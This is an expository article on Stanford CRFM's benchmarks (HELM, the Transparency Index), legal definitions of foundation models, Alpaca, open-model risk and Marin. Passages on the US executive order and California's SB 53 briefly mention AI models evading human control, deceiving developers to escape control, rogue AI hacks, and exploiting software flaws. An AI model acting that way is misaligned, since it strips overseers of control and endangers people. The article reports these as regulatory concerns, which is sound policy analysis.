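Robustness and fairness both correlated strongly with accuracy, so more accurate models were usually more robust and fair as well. But the Microsoft and Nvidia model's score on NarrativeQA fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the testers altered the text. Meta's OPT, the best model at predicting a set of tweets, needed about 40% more bits per byte for tweets in African American English than for those in White English, meaning it predicted them much less well.

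HELM Lite nevertheless dropped the disturbed texts, with the team citing the correlation. This is sensible for ranking models in general but less so for choosing one model for one job, because a correlation across many models can hide a collapse like the one on NarrativeQA. HELM Lite also dropped calibration, because outside users could no longer see the probabilities of many newer models. The team limited it to capabilities and left safety to a separate benchmark. A year after HELM's release, its main successor had thus given up much of the measurement beyond accuracy that the 2021 report had asked for, partly because companies had made it harder.

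### The mean win rate

To combine its scenarios into one ranking, HELM Lite used the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a given model beats on each scenario, averaged over all scenarios. Liang and colleagues preferred this to averaging the scores themselves because the scenarios use different metrics, whose points are not equivalent. They also noted a drawback, that a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison.

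Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three scenarios. A's mean win rate is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Now add models C and D, which lose to both A and B on the first two scenarios but score between them on the third. The table shows how many of the other three models A and B each beat now.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.67 |
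| B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.78 |

One model can overtake another on HELM's mean win rate even though neither model's score on any scenario has changed. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), which used HELM as its test case, found the mean win rate unreliable.

At least two later leaderboards use a plain average instead: Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) and *HELM Long Context* (September 2025), which tests how well models handle very long inputs. Adding a model no longer reorders the others, but tests with a wider range of scores again have more influence on the ranking. In the long-context results, scores for summarizing a novel run only from 0.11 to 0.176, while scores on one question-answering test run from 0.56 to 0.88. With five tests in the average, the best summarizer gains at most 0.013 over the worst, while the best model on the question-answering test gains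 0.064, so that test counts for almost five times as much in practice.

### Later versions and maintenance mode

The center and its partners extended HELM to images, audio and many specialized fields. Stanford CRFM's project overview, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists MedHELM, for medical tasks, among the papers that used the framework.

HELM Arabic combines seven existing tests. CRFM produced it with the company Arabic.AI, whose model came first overall and on six of the seven tests. CRFM publishes every prompt and response so that others can check the results. The ranking also leaves out models whose step-by-step "thinking" mode cannot be turned off. Four of the top ten models were open, which suggests that the gap between open and closed models that HELM found in 2022 had narrowed, at least for Arabic.

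CRFM also tried to make testing cheaper, using a method from educational testing called the Rasch model. It gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and an 88% chance if its ability is higher by 2. Once testers know the difficulties, they can pick the most informative questions for a particular model, which are those it has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. Stanford CRFM estimated difficulties for more than 78,000 questions from the answers of 183 models. In a trial with one model and one dataset, choosing questions this way gave a more accurate estimate of ability than choosing them at random.

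HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Volunteers keep the software running but will not add features or put new evaluations on the leaderboards. Users may still contribute well-known models and scenarios to the code. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* gives no reason for the change, although according to the policy the maintainers lack the "bandwidth" to support research collaborations. The leaderboards now cover only earlier models, although the 2022 paper had promised a "living benchmark".

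### How the Transparency Index works

HELM's team could test a model without knowing how its developer had built it. But test questions that had been in a model's training data would inflate its scores, and in 2022 only the developers could determine how many of these there were.

The Transparency Index consists of 100 indicators, each worth one point. They cover what goes into a model (such as data, labor and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and use. In the latest edition, for example, one indicator is whether the developer discloses how much energy the final training run used. Developers earn points for disclosure rather than good conduct. As Silicon Republic's *Leading AI models are lacking in transparency, report claims* explained, a company can earn a point by admitting that it does not pay its workers a living wage.

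*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its scoring process. Two members of the team judge every indicator independently and resolve any disagreements through discussion. In 2025 they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 judgments. Each company then receives its draft scores and has a week to make an initial response. Many then exchange emails or meet with the team. This stage raised scores by an average of 9.7 points in 2025, and AI21 Labs' score by 19.

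### Three editions

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who compiled the information | Index team | Developers | Developers (7), index team (6) |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 of the original 100 unchanged |

For the first edition, the team searched for public information. Meta scored highest, with 54 points, and Amazon lowest, with 12. The second edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), kept the same indicators but had developers submit their own reports. Developers disclosed new information in these reports on about 17 indicators each, which accounted for much of the rise in scores.

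In 2025 the average score fell from 58 to 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Midjourney and xAI tied for last with 14. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Stanford HAI's announcement of the edition, said that the industry was withholding key information.

Much of the fall in the average came from a change in which companies were included. Four of the thirteen (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index, and they averaged 21.5. The index also no longer included the developer that had scored 85 in 2024. The nine companies in both editions lost five or six points on average, about a third of the fall in the overall average.

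Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were modified and 9 stayed the same. Some became stricter. Previously a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had deliberately trained for. Other indicators became easier to meet; for example, a company now had to name only its five largest data sources instead of all of them.

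The method of collecting information also affected scores. All nine returning companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the index team searched for their information. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, largely because they could reveal facts that no search would have found. They also scored higher on six items that a company can disclose only by publishing something, such as the model's parameters, so they may have been more open to begin with.

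None of this fully explains Meta's fall. Meta wrote its own report for the index in both years, but it released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model in 2025, although it had released one for Llama 2. It still named the type of chip it used for training but no longer said how many. Other companies also stopped disclosing some information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Mistral's case is less clear, because the index scored an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and a different party wrote the report.

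IBM's score shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. IBM was the only company to identify the licensed data it used, and it reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But Granite is a small model, and IBM sells to businesses, which may want such details before they buy. The developers whose models probably used the most computing power disclosed the least about how much they used.

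The 2025 results are also relevant to the information HELM lacked. Twelve of the thirteen companies published results on their models' capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to reproduce those results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

### EleutherAI's criticism

Later in October 2023, EleutherAI published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, by Nathan Lambert and three coauthors. EleutherAI was the collective whose public code had helped the Stanford group train its first models. The critics argued that the index measured how well a company documented a commercial product. Their main example was BLOOM-Z, an open model from BigScience, a research collaboration that some of them had taken part in. BLOOM-Z lost points because BigScience had not disclosed,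 for example, how many people the model affected, which nobody can know about a model that anyone may download. The critics counted more than ten questions that did not apply to BLOOM-Z, along with several factual errors, and said its score should have been 85.

They thought GPT-4's score of 48 points, by contrast, was far too high. OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model. The critics calculated that releasing a model's parameters and training data, which researchers consider fundamental, was worth only 3 points out of 100. They also expected companies to treat the index as a game, which large companies would win by hiring people to write documents.

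In correspondence that the critics quoted in part, the index team said that developers who release a model's parameters score on six indicators. EleutherAI answered that OpenAI had earned five of those six for GPT-4 without releasing anything. The index team also said that a developer could earn points by stating that it does not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything that someone might ask about.

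The 2025 edition addresses some of these complaints, though Wan and colleagues do not credit the critique for the changes. It covers only companies, so a research collaboration like BigScience no longer has to answer questions meant for businesses. A developer that rents computing power can earn the point for energy use by naming the supplier that holds the figure. Evaluations count as reproducible only if the code and prompts are public. Lambert was an outside reviewer of the new indicators.

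The prediction that large companies would win has not come true so far. The startups Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66 in 2025, while Google scored 41 and Amazon 39. The worry about gaming is harder to dismiss, because nearly all of IBM's answers followed the format of examples supplied by the index team, although they included costs and other figures that most of its rivals keep secret. The complaint about weighting still applies, since publishing a model's parameters directly earns one point and Writer came second without doing so.

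No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December. Wan and colleagues expected scores on training data to rise in 2026, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

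## The term in law, and CRFM's work on open models

The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for foundation models. Legislators added some in 2023 using Stanford's term, but the final Act uses a different term. In the United States, a current California law uses Stanford's term, as did an executive order that is no longer in force.

### The EU AI Act

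The *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (general-purpose AI), a negotiating text from April 2023, defined a "foundational model", the form of the word that Stanford had deliberately avoided. The European Parliament had corrected the term to "foundation model" by June 14, when it adopted its amendments (*Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, by the law firm Fieldfisher, quotes the draft definition. It covers models "trained on broad data at scale" that developers have designed for "generality of output" and that people can adapt to many "distinctive tasks".

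The phrase about training also appears in the abstract of the 2021 report. The Parliament left out self-supervision and added the condition about design. That condition fits poorly with the report's account of emergence, in which much of a model's generality arises without being designed.

The draft separately defined a "general purpose AI system" as one that people could use for purposes its makers had not specifically intended. In the final negotiations with the EU's member states, the older term, "general purpose", replaced "foundation model". By December 2023, the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) defined a "general-purpose AI model", and the final Act, as the law firm CMS points out, does not mention foundation models.

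The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, quotes the final definition in *General-purpose AI models*. The model must display "significant generality", be capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and be suitable for integration into many downstream systems. The definition again mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", but only as an example. It therefore depends on what a model can do, while Stanford's depends on how developers train the model and what they can adapt it to. The final definition also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

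The definition gives no minimum size, but the European Commission supplied a rough one in guidelines adopted on July 18, 2025. They treat 10^23 training operations as an indication that a model is general-purpose if it can also generate text, speech, images or video. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23. BERT, one of Stanford's original examples, took far less and was not built to generate text, so it would not qualify. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which the Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. Providers of such models have extra duties, including testing for these risks and reporting serious incidents.

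The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing them a year later, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Grading developers against the draft

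The day after the Parliament's vote, CRFM published its assessment of ten developers, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023). The researchers found 22 requirements for foundation model providers in the draft and chose the 12 that they could judge from public information. They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each requirement, so the maximum total was 48. Two researchers scored every developer independently, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and the whole team settled the differences.

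BLOOM, the open model from the BigScience collaboration, came first with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 scored 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21, as Tech Brew (2023) reported. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each scored less than 10, according to Techzine's *Research*.

Most developers did badly in four areas: copyrighted training data, energy use, risk mitigation, and testing. None of the ten explained which risks it had failed to mitigate and why, as the draft required. Open developers did better at disclosing their data and computing power (EleutherAI earned 19 of 20 points), and closed developers did better on deployment (PaLM 2 earned 11 of 12), which is easier to monitor when users reach a model through the company's own service. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compliance was within reach because taking the better of OpenAI's and BigScience's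 scores on each requirement gives a total of 42.

That conclusion is somewhat optimistic. No single developer had earned the 42 points, and a company cannot easily combine BigScience's openness with OpenAI's control over deployment. The ten requirements the team left out included some of the most demanding, so the scores understate the difficulty of complying with the whole draft. The team acknowledged this and said its reading of the draft was not real statutory interpretation. The grades do not show who complies with the law today, because the Act and the companies' practices have changed.

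### The US executive order and its successor

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, "generally uses self-supervision", works in a wide range of contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or the economy, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block these uses.

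The order's definition is closer to Stanford's wording on self-supervision than either European definition is, but it covers a much narrower class of models. The order also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 training operations for judging whether a model could help with malicious cyber activity.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the White House's notice to Congress (*House Document 119-28*, 2025). His order on advanced AI, signed on June 2, 2026, uses the term "covered frontier model" without defining it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies had until August 1 to define the term and produce a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities. Companies may voluntarily let the government examine such a model for 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners.

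### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The act defines a foundation model as one trained on "a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" (text reproduced in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning.

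| Definition | Training | Range of uses | Minimum size | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford report, 2021 | Broad data, usually self-supervised | Adaptable to many tasks | None | None |
| European Parliament's draft, 2023 | Broad data at scale | Adaptable to many tasks | None | Designed for generality |
| US executive order, 2023 | Broad data, generally self-supervised | Applicable in many contexts | Tens of billions of parameters | Good at dangerous tasks |
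| Final EU Act, 2024 | Self-supervision only as an example | Performs many tasks; fits many systems | None in the definition | Not confined to pre-market research |
| California, 2025 | Broad data | Adaptable to many tasks | None (10^26 operations for a frontier model) | Designed for generality |

Most of the duties in California's law apply only to frontier models. Their developers must publish a report with each new model and inform the state's Office of Emergency Services of any critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

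The law counts an event as an incident only if it involves a death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer to escape control and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reported that a hack involving OpenAI fell outside the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said that was a mistake.

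From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The law requires it to favor definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is easy to apply before training but harder to verify, because the companies that probably use the most computing power disclose the least about it. More efficient training could also produce a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

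New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override them. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one proposal to do so.

### How much of this came from Stanford

The best-documented influence is in California. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Newsom set up a working group to advise on frontier models. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), lists Bommasani as one of two lead writers and Liang as a senior advisor. Wiener then expanded SB 53 with provisions based on the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. An analysis for the California Assembly described the bill as an attempt to implement those recommendations,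 and the Act cites the report.

This evidence shows that two of the 2021 report's authors influenced policy four years later, but not where California's definition came from. The condition about design and the odd phrase "distinctive tasks" are in the European Parliament's draft but not in Stanford's definition, so California's drafters probably took them from the European text, directly or through another document.

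Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) says that the center "extensively engaged with EU legislators", but only in the months after the Parliament had adopted its definition. The shared wording makes it very likely that the Parliament borrowed from the report. The shared term and the phrase about self-supervision suggest that the US order did too, though in both cases the only evidence is the resemblance.

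### Alpaca

CRFM also built its own models. In March 2023, academics had no freely available model that followed instructions nearly as well as OpenAI's. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca, a rough imitation of an OpenAI model, for less than $600.

The Alpaca team started with 175 human-written instructions and answers from an earlier project, Self-Instruct. They gave samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and had it generate 52,000 different instructions with answers in the same style, for less than $500 in fees. They then fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on these examples. That took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. These figures exclude the cost of training text-davinci-003 and LLaMA, which OpenAI and Meta had already paid.

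Five of the student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. The instructions covered everyday requests such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, the true rate of preference for Alpaca could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The judges also rated only short answers to single requests and did not systematically check facts. Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974.

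The team put a demonstration online, with a filter for harmful content and a watermark to make Alpaca's text detectable. They later took it down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacy, and said it had mostly served its purpose. They had already banned commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop a competing model.

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this kind of copying more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned open models of several sizes on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied examples covered well. They had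 picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but not its knowledge. Using a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

Imitation has since worked better for reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned small open models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model, most of which included the steps leading to the answer. One of these small models, with 7 billion parameters like Alpaca, solved 55.5% of the problems from a 2024 American high school mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. The small model's base had already been trained extensively in mathematics, so the Berkeley team's point about base models still applies.

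### Marginal risk

Taori and colleagues defended releasing Alpaca's data and code on the ground that, once they had described such a simple recipe, the files themselves added little danger. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Open models carry particular risks because a developer cannot monitor their use or take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. But much of what people fear from them was possible before. The method is meant to isolate marginal risk, the part that open models add, through six questions:

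1. What exactly is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. What defenses against it already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk, given those defenses?
5. How easily could people defend themselves against the addition?
6. What does the analysis assume, and what remains uncertain?

Criminals who look for unknown flaws in software, for example, already have skilled people and automated tools. Defenders have the same tools, and can fix a flaw once they know about it. An open model therefore adds risk to the extent that it finds flaws with less money or effort than those tools, or lets less skilled people find them. Defenders can use the model too, and may have had a stronger closed one for months, but many devices never receive updates. Any estimate of the added risk depends on assumptions about how long that head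 start lasts and how quickly people install the fixes.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their questions to published studies of misuse and found that most left several unanswered. They concluded that the research was too limited to establish the marginal risk in many areas. The US government took a similar position that year in a report on open models, which the Commerce Department's NTIA produced in response to Biden's order. The report adopted the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model and recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open models for the time being.

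An important objection is that the method may understate the risk from more capable models. A 2024 finding of little evidence applies only to the models of that time. Two years later, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) described cases in which models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. A developer that revises its assessment in response to such evidence cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded and may have improved.

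The choice of baseline is another difficulty. If each new model is compared with existing AI models, each release may add only a little risk, even as the total becomes large. California's law avoids part of this problem by excluding other foundation models from the baseline. It disregards the risk from information a model provides only if the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model.

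The objection is a reason to set the baseline carefully and to look ahead, and both are compatible with the six questions. The questions are less useful for deciding what to do while the evidence is missing. Singer and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma", because policymakers may write bad rules if they act early but may be too late to prevent harm if they wait.

### The gap between open and private models

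The 2021 report predicted that the gap between industry's private models and those open to everyone would stay large or grow. Open models consistently trailed in HELM's 2022 results, but the gap then narrowed. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader index of capabilities, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Because the two methods differ, the gap may have narrowed less than these estimates suggest. In late 2026, the best open models, which are Chinese, are still only months behind the best public closed models, although the leading companies have stronger unreleased models.

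The report did not foresee that companies would spend large sums on models and then give the parameters away, as Meta did with LLaMA and DeepSeek and Alibaba did later. The public therefore depends on decisions that a company can reverse. Mistral, for example, went from an open entry to a closed one in the Transparency Index. Most of these companies also keep their training data private. The forecast is more accurate for models that universities and other public groups can train themselves.

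### Marin

CRFM announced Marin, its own attempt at such a model, in May 2025 as an "open lab". Marin publishes the finished model, its data and code, and a record of its experiments, including failures. Researchers post the purpose of an experiment on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before submitting the code for others to review. Anyone can watch the training run live.

Marin's first large model had 8 billion parameters and beat Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on 14 of 19 standard tests. A 32-billion-parameter model followed in October 2025. Its error rate jumped repeatedly during training, much as the Stanford group's copies of GPT-2 had become unstable four years earlier. The team fixed the problem by changing the network's design partway through the run, and this time published an account of the problem and the fix.

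The larger model did better overall than OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, which had been the leading base model with public data and code. It came close to models of similar size from Google and Alibaba, whose data are private. It was the largest model Marin had completed by the end of 2025. Its training took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations. That meets the European Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model but is only about an eightieth of California's threshold for a frontier model.
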